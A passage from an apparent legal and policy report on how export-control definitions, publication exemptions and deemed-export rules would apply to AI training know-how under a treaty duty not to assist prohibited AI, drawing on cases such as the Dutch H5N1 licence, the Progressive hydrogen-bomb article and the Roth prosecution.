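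### Four AI items under the definitions

In a 2026 SIPRI analysis, Kolja Brockmann applied the regimes' definitions to AI algorithms, training data and finished models. All of them could conceivably count as technical data, and some as software, which the lists cover if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. It is harder to determine whether they are required for anything on a list.

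The table covers four AI items and two customers. The first customer wants a model to steer the five-axis tape-laying machine, and the second is training a very large general-purpose model, which is not a listed item. The results assume that the material is unpublished and that no catch-all control applies.

| AI item | Form | For the tape-laying machine | For the large general model |
|---|---|---|---|
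| General learning algorithm | Technical data | No licence | No licence |
| Full training recipe with settings | Technical data, with software if it includes code | Licence, if the recipe is what produces five-axis control | No licence |
| Curated data set | Technical data, arguably | Licence, if someone curated it to produce that control | No licence |
| An hour of advice | Technical assistance | Depends on what the adviser explains | No licence |

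The same general learning algorithm can train a translation program or a guidance system. SIPRI concluded that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were itself controlled. Such an algorithm contributes to a model's controlled features in roughly the way a textbook on motors contributes to a machine tool's fifth axis.

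A full training recipe includes the network design, the order of the training stages, the data mixture and the settings at each stage. It can be specific enough to pass the test if following it produces a model that gives the machine its controlled function. Any computer code in the recipe may count as software specially designed for the machine, which would bring the code under a separate entry.

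Raw data enables very little by itself. SIPRI noted that developers usually select, label and structure data before they train a model on it, and that these choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. An official can look for that intention in the data set. This is easier with arms manufacturers, many of which build or commission proprietary data sets for one purpose. It is harder with off-the-shelf data that suits many uses, and SIPRI warned that controls on all widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. It is also unclear whether a training set counts as technical data, because the regimes' examples are mostly documents that tell a person what to do, while a training set supplies examples to a computer. To include it, an official would have to stretch the word "instructions" or rely on the phrase "such as".

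Advice counts as technical assistance because the definition includes consulting services, but whether the adviser needs a licence depends on what the advice contains. An engineer who spends an hour-long consultation on common reasons why training runs fail has conveyed nothing peculiar to the machine. If he spends even five minutes of that hour explaining the setting that makes the fifth axis work, he has exported required technology.

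The last column of the table matters most for an AI treaty. A complete recipe for training one of the world's most capable models could go abroad without a licence under these rules, because they tie controls on technology to listed items and the model is not one of them. The nuclear catch-all would apply if the recipient meant to use the recipe in designing a warhead, but the danger of the model itself would not trigger it.

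Recent revisions of the lists have not clearly changed this. The European Union updated its dual-use list on 15 November 2025. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the list included for the first time emerging-technology items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list* highlights quantum computing and semiconductors among the technologies affected. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no amendment to the General Notes, where the EU sets out its "required" rule. Wassenaar's members also revised their lists in December 2025, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). In 2026, SIPRI nevertheless described the application of multilateral standards to AI as open to interpretation. It proposed new entries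 for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would make training data and models easier to classify.

Adding prohibited AI to a list would solve only part of the problem. If the entry covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, the "required" test would catch techniques for keeping very large runs stable, because a developer needs them to pass the threshold. It would probably miss the university team's method for halving the computation needed for training, because that method is just as useful below the threshold and might even let a developer reach the same performance without crossing it. The method could still contribute significantly to a prohibited run in the ICRC's sense, because the treaty test depends on how much the knowledge helps, whereas the "required" test depends on how specific it is.

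### What the documents leave out

Stewart's report starts from the observation that producing anything complex takes equipment, materials, recorded information and tacit knowledge, which the producer must usually combine over many rounds of trial and correction. He had earlier studied Chinese efforts to make carbon fibre. Chinese firms had legally bought equipment, taken over foreign companies and hired outside experts, but by the time he wrote, they had mastered only the most common industrial grades in more than batch quantities.

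The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which is what expert scientists know but cannot fully put into words. The four activities in this report differ in how much of it they pass on. For example, a paper conveys little, while two years in a laboratory may convey a great deal. A non-assistance duty should therefore concentrate on people if tacit knowledge matters a lot, but publishing becomes the more serious leak if it matters little.

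Bromley and Maletta discuss three nuclear cases that bear on this. In the first, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Soviet scientists still needed four more years to test their own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, although the Americans had had to invent everything. Bromley and Maletta follow the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who attribute much of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Soviet scientists lacked the judgement that the Americans had built up through repeated tests, and they had to reinvent many of the processes.

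But the four years are weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the Soviet Union also lacked uranium, reactors and factories at first. A plutonium bomb needs plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948, fourteen months before the test of August 1949. Even a perfectly trained team would have had to wait for that reactor. The case does show that a very good description was not enough.

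Abdul Qadeer Khan worked as a metallurgist in the Netherlands for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, and took home blueprints of two of its designs. Back in Pakistan, he started the country's centrifuge programme using the blueprints, what he had learned at work and his contacts among clandestine suppliers. The case fits the claim that documents work best with a person who understands them, but it does not show how much the designs, the experience and the suppliers each contributed, because Khan had all three. The network he later ran sold nuclear technology to other countries, and the historian Michael Aaron Dennis suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge may have held some of them back.

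China supplied Pakistan with a weapon design and enriched uranium. Dennis argues that this support had a negligible effect on how quickly Pakistan developed its bomb, since its scientists still had to learn how to build one. An American official made the same point, remarking that having a cookbook does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis's claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because nobody can observe how Pakistan would have done without the design, and a proven design at least spares a team some dead ends. If the design really saved almost no time, the ICRC's test might class it as a minimal contribution, even though handing over a warhead design is one of the clearest examples of forbidden help. The question never arose in that form because China did not join the NPT until 1992.

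Personal help can also fail to transfer know-how. In the 1970s a Chinese company arranged to buy and assemble a Rolls-Royce jet engine, hoping to copy it, and its British partners offered training and assistance. The company failed to master the technology, partly because it made few engines and partly because it was reluctant to show the British what it was doing, which limited the mistakes they could correct.

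Bromley and Maletta conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge may not stop a programme but can slow it. They add that it is a smaller obstacle now than it was for the first nuclear programmes, because scientists have written down part of what was once tacit and digital computers now perform calculations that people used to do by hand.

### Whether help leads to weapons

Statistical studies cover many more countries than these cases do. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examines sensitive nuclear assistance, which Kroenig defines as help designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. It finds that over the second half of the twentieth century, states that received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than otherwise similar states.

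Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used a wider measure and reached a more troubling result. It drew on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, covering reactors, materials and training, that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. States that had received more of this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, particularly if they also faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains scientists and supplies equipment for peaceful purposes.

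One objection is that governments that already want nuclear weapons, or want to keep the option open, will seek more nuclear cooperation, so the ambition would lead to the help. Researchers can control for threats, wealth and alliances, but they cannot directly observe secret intentions. The sample is also small, since only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticised this kind of research for relying on uncertain judgements about which states had weapons programmes and when those programmes began. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes add technical capacity but also attract scrutiny and make a country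 more vulnerable to sanctions.

Kroenig's narrow result is the most credible of these, because the help he counted bears directly on making a weapon. The evidence on general cooperation is too contested to justify banning such cooperation. This comparison is a reason for the illustrative clause to treat help with engineering very large training runs differently from a general education in machine learning, even though both could some day benefit a prohibited project.

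### How tacit AI know-how is

AI know-how is easier to write down than nuclear engineering know-how because much of a training recipe is computer code, which a recipient can run without first understanding it. A failed small experiment also costs little, and the researcher sees the result within hours, so a beginner with a few chips can build up judgement that a Soviet bomb designer could acquire only through expensive tests.

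Engineers get fewer chances to practise on very large training runs. Meta published its engineers' logbook from training OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step changes the model. The logbook shows that developers can write down some of this experience, but a company that wants to protect its lead has good reason not to publish it.

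A more recent example is R1, a model released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek published the model and a paper on how it had used trial and error to teach the model to reason, but it did not release its training code or data. Within weeks, researchers elsewhere had reproduced the basic effect in small models on simple puzzles. Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing code and data. The idea spread almost at once, but reproducing the full result took more work. The missing code and data could be recorded, which makes them technical data rather than tacit skill.

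*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic test from OpenAI, measured how well AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch, without using the original code. The best agent earned 21 per cent of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. With more time, they might have come much closer to a full replication. The agents' scores date from early 2025 and should not be taken as a limit on what agents can do now, because developers have since released much more capable models.

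Such agents could package research skill so that the user no longer needs it, as the digital computer did for bomb design. A weak team with a published method and a capable agent may get further than the nuclear cases would suggest. Publishing would then matter more, and human advisers less. The agent's help could also count as technical assistance, because the regimes define the term by examples such as instruction, working knowledge and consulting services, and do not require a human to provide them. A company that rents out an agent which diagnoses a foreign developer's failing run may be supplying the same help as the engineer on the phone, without any employee knowing.

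## Publishing algorithmic advances

A research paper can be technical data under the export-control definitions. Without exemptions, scientists would need a licence before telling foreign colleagues anything specific about a listed item. The regimes avoid most of this burden by exempting two kinds of knowledge.

### The moment of release

Under the Wassenaar definition, which Bromley and Maletta quote, technology is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Textbooks and papers that anyone can download qualify. The regimes also exempt basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn how things fundamentally behave and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", and the minimum information that a patent application needs.

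The phrase "has been made available" covers only technology that is already public. Once a paper is online, anyone may send it anywhere. Until then, the manuscript is not in the public domain, and emailing it to a foreign editor can be an export of controlled technology. The author may therefore need a licence to publish it. The basic research exemption applies only if the work had no specific practical aim.

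American law mostly avoids this puzzle. The US rules on dual-use exports treat a manuscript as published once the author submits it to a journal or an open conference, provided she intends it to become public if accepted. They also exempt "fundamental research", both basic and applied. Research qualifies, whatever its purpose, if researchers ordinarily publish such results and have accepted no restrictions on publishing them.

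In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful science from open universities. In 1982, the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the government should classify it, and agencies should consider whether to do so before they award the grant.

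The directive does not protect proprietary research or industrial development, so it does not cover a company's unpublished training recipe. It is also only executive policy, so a later president could withdraw it, and a broad treaty duty might give him a reason to.

The United States is stricter about military technology. In 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly in its rules that people need government permission before they first publish military technical data or otherwise put it in the public domain. It described this as an existing requirement.

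### A licence for a flu paper

The Dutch government had to decide the question for a scientific paper in 2012. H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, an American journal.

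The US government had funded the work, and its advisory board on biosecurity first recommended that the journal leave out details of the method. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law for judging the risks of a manuscript, so they turned to export control. The European Union's dual-use list included highly dangerous H5 viruses and the technology for producing them, so sending the manuscript to the United States could count as an export.

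Fouchier at first vowed never to request a permit for a scientific manuscript because he did not want to set a precedent, CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000, and he applied under protest on 24 April 2012. The government granted the licence three days later, and *Science* published the H5N1 paper in June. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

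The medical centre then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed permission. He claimed both exemptions, arguing that his methods had been in the scientific literature since 2000 and that his aim was to understand how the virus spreads among mammals. In September 2013 the District Court in Haarlem rejected both claims. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out the court's reasoning. The methods were known, but the team's choices in using them had led to entirely new results, so those results were not in the public domain. Showing how to make the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. The court interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation is mainly meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that the court also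 said scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

Under this reasoning, the public domain exemption does little for authors, because journals publish new findings. The court even took *Science*'s interest as a sign that the findings were new. The basic research exemption would not help most machine-learning papers either, since they usually aim to make a model better or cheaper. If prohibited AI were on a control list, the Haarlem court would probably find that neither exemption covered the university team's paper on training with half the computation. The team would then need a licence unless officials decided that such a general method was not "required" for the listed item. In the United States, the team could submit the same paper freely.

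In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling without ruling on the merits. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one, so he had suffered no harm that a court could remedy. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, told Arms Control Law that the common opinion was that the licence requirement still applied. A researcher who disputed it would have to sue before applying, and few want to wait years to publish.

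The case also showed that a rule about crossing borders fits publication awkwardly. Van der Bruggen noted that, formally, an author who published in a Dutch journal would not need a licence, although readers worldwide might have the article within minutes. Fouchier had presented his first results in Malta before anyone asked about a permit. The Joint Research Centre could not say whether the exporter of a paper is the author, who sends it, or the editor, who passes it to reviewers abroad. A paper also has no end-user whom an official could check. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about a hundred papers a year on listed germs.

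The Joint Research Centre defended the procedure by observing that a licence requirement is not a prohibition. During the procedure, the government weighed the risks and the scientists learned that their work could be misused. This defence is weaker for a non-assistance duty, because a licensing officer may approve an export whose benefits outweigh its risks, while the illustrative clause does not provide for such balancing. If publishing a paper would assist a prohibited project, the government must not publish it, however useful it is to everyone else.

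### The hydrogen bomb article

An American court went further than the Dutch officials and stopped a publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", and the government sued to prevent it.

The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing secret nuclear-weapons data "with reason to believe" that others will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government invoked the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that anyone diligent could find it. The government argued that publicly available facts can become dangerous when an author selects and combines them. Judge Robert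 Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government and barred the magazine from printing the technical passages. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country "move faster" by sparing it dead ends, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many capable scientists. He cited a serious oversight by French physicists in the late 1930s. Their equation did not fully account for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. When the magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually, Warren answered that how long they took could be very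 important.

The judge's reasoning resembles the broad reading of the illustrative clause. He treated saving a country time in building the bomb as enough harm, and he did not require the magazine to want any country to have it. The statute went beyond the ICRC's test in one respect, because "reason to believe" is easier to prove than knowledge that help will follow in the ordinary course of events. The article was for the general public, and the judge did not identify a particular country that would use it.

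Other newspapers printed the information, the government abandoned the case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No appeal court endorsed Warren's ruling. The ruling shows that an American judge may stop a publication to prevent proliferation, but the case concerned the most destructive weapon ever built, and Congress had passed a specific statute. Neither condition would apply to a paper on efficient AI training unless a treaty and new legislation changed that.

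### Encryption code and intrusion software

Computer code is harder to classify than an article, because it both explains a method and carries it out. In the early 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and officials later conceded that his paper did not need a licence but maintained that his source code did.

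A US federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing system was unlawful because officials faced no firm deadline and no prompt review by a court. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post publicly available encryption code if they notified officials.

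Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same controls because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export his textbook chapter on paper, including its code, but needed a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge accepted the distinction in 1998, reasoning that code is mainly functional, like a machine. In 2000 an appeal court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, although courts may weigh what the code can do against the freedom to share it. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules.

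The two cases therefore never produced a final judgment on whether a government may license the publication of code. They do suggest that a vague licensing scheme with no deadlines would fare badly in American courts. If the clause exempted papers but restricted code, it would spare most scientific speech while still blocking the part that saves an AI developer the most work. However, a capable reader or a coding agent could turn a good paper back into code, much as an encryption user abroad could scan a printed listing.

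The dispute over intrusion software shows how a narrower control can harm the people it is meant to protect. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer runs. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added software and technology connected with its development or use to their control list, because police and intelligence agencies were buying such tools to monitor people's computers and phones. According to Bromley and Maletta, security researchers objected that the wording also covered ordinary defensive work, such as testing networks by attacking them and reporting flaws to the companies that can repair them.

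The public domain exemption made the problem worse. A researcher could publish a full account of a flaw, which criminals could read, without a licence. The exemption did not apply if she described the flaw privately to the foreign manufacturer so that it could fix it first. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entry and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. The government postponed the rules and asked the other members to change the entry's text. They made only minor adjustments in 2016, but in 2017 they added notes that exclude software updates, the disclosure of flaws and the response to cyber incidents. The United States did not put its own version into force until 2022.

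An AI treaty that exempted published papers but restricted private exchanges would repeat the 2013 mistake. Two laboratories that found a dangerous weakness in a training method could publish it but could not discuss it privately with each other. The revision suggests that a treaty could avoid this by naming the protected activities in advance, although the security community had to spend four years showing which activities those were.

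### How quickly others use a published method

How much a paper could help a prohibited project depends on how much methods matter and how quickly other developers adopt them. Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by how much less computation is needed to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI compared more than 200 results on standard tests of how well models predict text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a method that halves the computation a developer needs equals about eight months of average progress.

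The estimate covers the whole field and does not show what a typical paper contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from the same years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier estimate implied a gain of about 22,000 times. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run. A new method may therefore look unimportant when a university team tests it on a few chips and still be valuable to a developer with many thousands, so researchers would have trouble judging in advance whether their contribution was significant.

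Neither study measures improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to check its reasoning. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved results on the relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. The techniques usually cost less than one per cent as much as the original training run. A threshold based only on the computation used in the main run would not cover these improvements.

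In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had matched the best American ones about seven months later on average, using an index that combines many tests. That figure cannot isolate the effect of papers, because Chinese companies also had their own discoveries, experienced staff and the ability to learn from American models' outputs. But it shows that controls on knowledge could gain little time at the frontier unless they also covered those other routes.

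Published methods can spread quickly. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published evidence that most developers were training models that were too large on too little text for the computation they used. Less than a year later, Meta released models that drew on the finding. Other groups reproduced the basic effect of DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release.

The leading American companies now publish much less. OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had begun to delay strategic papers on generative AI by six months. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of the most detailed accounts of their training methods. A ban on publication would therefore change little at the companies that already keep their methods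 secret, and would mainly restrict universities and the companies that publish to catch up or to win users. It would fail if an important publisher was in a country outside the treaty.

### A paper with no chosen reader

SIPRI notes that developers usually make basic learning algorithms open source and share them widely. The university team's paper is a typical case. To consider publication separately from the question of whose conduct counts, suppose that the team works in a government laboratory and publishes in its official capacity, so that the state itself has published the paper.

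The paper can contribute significantly to a prohibited run by halving its cost, if the developer would not otherwise have had the method. The mental element is harder to establish, because the laboratory knows only that thousands of strangers will read the paper. However, the ICRC's test depends on what the state knows about the consequences of its conduct, and does not require the helper to choose a recipient.

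If no government knows of a prohibited project, publishing is lawful on the broad reading, because the laboratory knows only that the method could help such a project. Foreseeability should not be enough. Any useful method for training large models will foreseeably reach whoever trains the largest ones, so a foreseeability test would turn the clause into a ban on publishing most work in the field. Some proposed AI treaties would ban the research itself, but the illustrative clause does not.

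The answer changes if the government has good intelligence that a particular developer abroad is about to start a prohibited run, is short of chips and is adopting every published method that saves computation. The government can then be practically certain that the developer will use the paper. On the broad reading, publishing it would probably be a breach, and its availability to other readers would be no defence. The government would be in a similar position to the power company that knows what its dedicated line supplies.

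This result is awkward because scientists may publish less if their government has a better intelligence service, and a government that prefers not to know keeps more freedom. Intelligence officers would also have to tell laboratory directors why a harmless-looking paper must wait, which could reveal what the officers know about the foreign project.

On the narrow reading, both publications are lawful because the laboratory intends to inform science, not to support the run. That reading would still cover a government that used publication to disguise assistance. For example, officials might learn that a chip fault was causing an ally's prohibited run to fail, and tell the laboratory to post a detailed fix for that exact fault without the usual review. Anyone could read the paper, but its timing and content would show that the government meant to help the ally. Sending the ally an early draft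 would be stronger evidence, because the sender chooses who receives a draft.

Most papers come from universities and companies, so the government's own conduct would usually consist of awarding a grant before anyone knew the results. Fouchier and his colleagues, for example, were surprised by their own success. Van der Bruggen and others therefore advised Dutch authorities to consider misuse from the funding stage through the rest of a project. For AI, a funding agency could ask whether a study would chiefly benefit training runs above the treaty's limit. A study of how to keep 100,000 chips working together would raise that question more directly than one on efficient training in general.

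If the treaty sets a compute threshold, the developer might use the method to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so stay below the limit. The paper would then have frustrated the treaty's purpose without breaching the non-assistance clause, which forbids help only with prohibited AI. The non-assistance duty can't solve this by itself, but a treaty could lower its threshold as methods improve.

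### The case against restricting papers

Free expression is the most obvious objection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to impart information of all kinds across borders, and it permits only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. A treaty clause that never mentions publication is a poor legal basis for censoring a university. American courts would be stricter still, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution and those courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance is unlawful.

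Supporters of restrictions can cite Warren, who reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but that wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. Enemark considers irreversibility a reason for extreme caution only where the harm really is irreversible, and he notes that even a flu pandemic ends. Anyone who signs a treaty against prohibited AI presumably believes that the danger is closer to the one Warren feared. But this argument applies to a few decisive methods, and it would be hard to claim that the average efficiency paper describes one. Governments can also control what their own laboratories publish without censoring anyone else.

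Restrictions also hinder the checking of results because, as Enemark notes, other researchers cannot repeat or test an experiment without its methods. When the American board wanted to cut details from the H5N1 papers, the editors of *Nature* and *Science* raised a different objection, that influenza researchers needed the full details to protect public health. Enemark also points out that secrecy can cause suspicion between states, since a government that hides methods it considers dangerous may look as if it is running a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its parties to share peaceful science as well as to withhold help with weapons. Secrecy would cause the same suspicion under an AI treaty, because open papers are one of the few ways governments can see what foreign laboratories are doing.

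He proposes a permit under which the scientists would send their full findings only to named people with a legitimate need. The government would send the findings and the list of names to every member state of the convention. Export officials could then check the end-users, which they cannot do for an ordinary publication. The scheme would suit AI less well than virology. Researchers handle dangerous viruses in a limited number of special laboratories, while many thousands of people train AI models, and a method a few pages long is easy to leak. The scheme might work for a few findings about very large training runs, where perhaps a dozen organisations could check the result anyway.

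Safety research raises the sharpest conflict. Methods for making models follow instructions reliably have also made them more useful and profitable. In 2017, partly for safety reasons, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour, and developers later used the approach to turn language models into commercial assistants. On the broad reading, publishing such a method could count as assisting a prohibited project, but withholding it could leave that project, and every permitted one, with a less controllable model. A named exemption like Wassenaar's for reporting flaws would protect this work, but researchers would have good reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety research, so someone would have to judge their claims.

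The remaining objection is that others will soon find the same method independently, and there is strong evidence for it. While Fouchier was working in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka reached a similar result by a different route and published first. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, without revealing the training method. By late January 2025 both DeepSeek and Moonshot had published reports on comparable training. However, they already knew that the approach worked, which is valuable information, and they may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs. Small teams can make many such discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and found that researchers limited to eight high-end chips could still have developed half of them.

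Warren replied that time matters. Enemark adds that a good article collects and explains scattered facts for readers who lack the skill to do so themselves. Both replies are sound, but they make the value of secrecy depend on the length of the delay. If rivals would find a method in four months, publishing it now saves a prohibited project at most four months. A government could remove much of that advantage by delaying the paper for about as long, as DeepMind reportedly does for commercial reasons, and could then allow full publication.

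## Training and employing foreign researchers

While a paper's publication is delayed, its researchers can still explain the method to colleagues, including the failed attempts that the paper leaves out. Some of those colleagues come from abroad and will go home. A government that wants to control this transfer has to decide whether to regulate the moment when a foreigner learns something or the moment when somebody crosses a border.

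### The deemed-export rule

In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is a **deemed export**, meaning that the law treats it as an export to that person's own country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, applies the rule to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

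Suppose a company in California makes the five-axis tape-laying machine and employs an engineer from China. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release occurs if she inspects something that reveals controlled technology, even a single drawing, or if anyone explains the technology to her in speech or writing. A colleague who gives her a password, knowing that it will let her open controlled files, needs the same authorisation as he would to send her the files. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at an American national laboratory, also counts hands-on training with controlled equipment as a release.

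The company must then work out which nationality the rule assigns to the engineer. American citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees are exempt. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence decides. In an example from BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British, even while working in the United States. Where someone's status is unclear, officials look at family, professional and financial ties. The separate rules on military technology are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residence, so an Iranian who became Canadian twenty years ago still counts as Iranian.

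According to BIS, a company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign engineer only if sending the same technology to her country would require one. It does not need a licence to hire her, because the rules control what she learns, not her employment. BIS says it looks closely at workplaces because nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Employers of foreign researchers must also declare on certain work-visa petitions whether the job will require a licence, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*.

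Links to a blacklisted organisation can matter more than nationality. Suppose a company teaches an Indian engineer who is on sabbatical from a body on the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign organisations. This counts as teaching his employer, so the company needs a licence even for technology it could otherwise send to India freely. If he has left that employer, the ordinary rules apply.

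Published information and fundamental research are exempt, as they are for papers, and so is anything a university teaches in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory. A professor may therefore teach reactor physics to foreign students, but she may need a licence to explain a sponsor's confidential design to one of them in conversation.

The United States has repeatedly relaxed its deemed export rule for the technologies it guards most closely. Its controls on advanced AI chips cover the technology for making them but exclude deemed exports, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore work on chip designs that his employer could not email to Shanghai without a licence. Older anti-terrorism controls still apply to nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to the National Law Review.

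BIS took a similar approach in September 2024, when it restricted the technology behind a new generation of transistors. Staff from China and other countries of concern could keep working under a general licence if their company already employed them on 6 September 2024 and reported on them every year (Orrick, *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing*, 2024). BIS explained in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) that it wanted to avoid disrupting research already under way.

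In January 2025 BIS introduced the one American control aimed directly at frontier models. It listed the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted regular employees of companies based in favoured countries, the National Law Review reported. "Regular" meant employed for at least a year or close to it, so a foreign student on a summer placement might have needed a licence to see weights that permanent staff could see without one. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes, but the provision on weights was still in the regulations in August 2026.

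Even if enforced, the control would have covered finished weights but not the skill of producing them. A frontier laboratory can generally teach its training methods to foreign staff without a licence, because those methods are not "required" for anything on the control list. American officials have therefore applied the deemed-export rule sparingly where companies depend on foreign engineers. A treaty clause that forbade assistance "in any way" would not allow them that discretion.

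### The Roth case

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and retired professor at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known academic to go to prison for this kind of transfer. Through a small local company, he worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. Two of his graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, had access to the project's technical data. Roth also took project documents on a lecture trip to China in 2006.

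A jury convicted Roth in 2008 on 18 counts, most of them under the Arms Export Control Act, and a judge sentenced him to four years in July 2009. The exemption for fundamental research did not apply because the military contract restricted what the researchers could share. Roth maintained that the data were not yet controlled at that stage, but he had carried on after the university's export-control officer warned him that they were.

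In 2011 a federal appeal court upheld Roth's conviction. It held that the government had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the list of controlled military items. The offence was complete when the students saw the data, so the prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran learned anything useful, or that either student meant to pass anything on.

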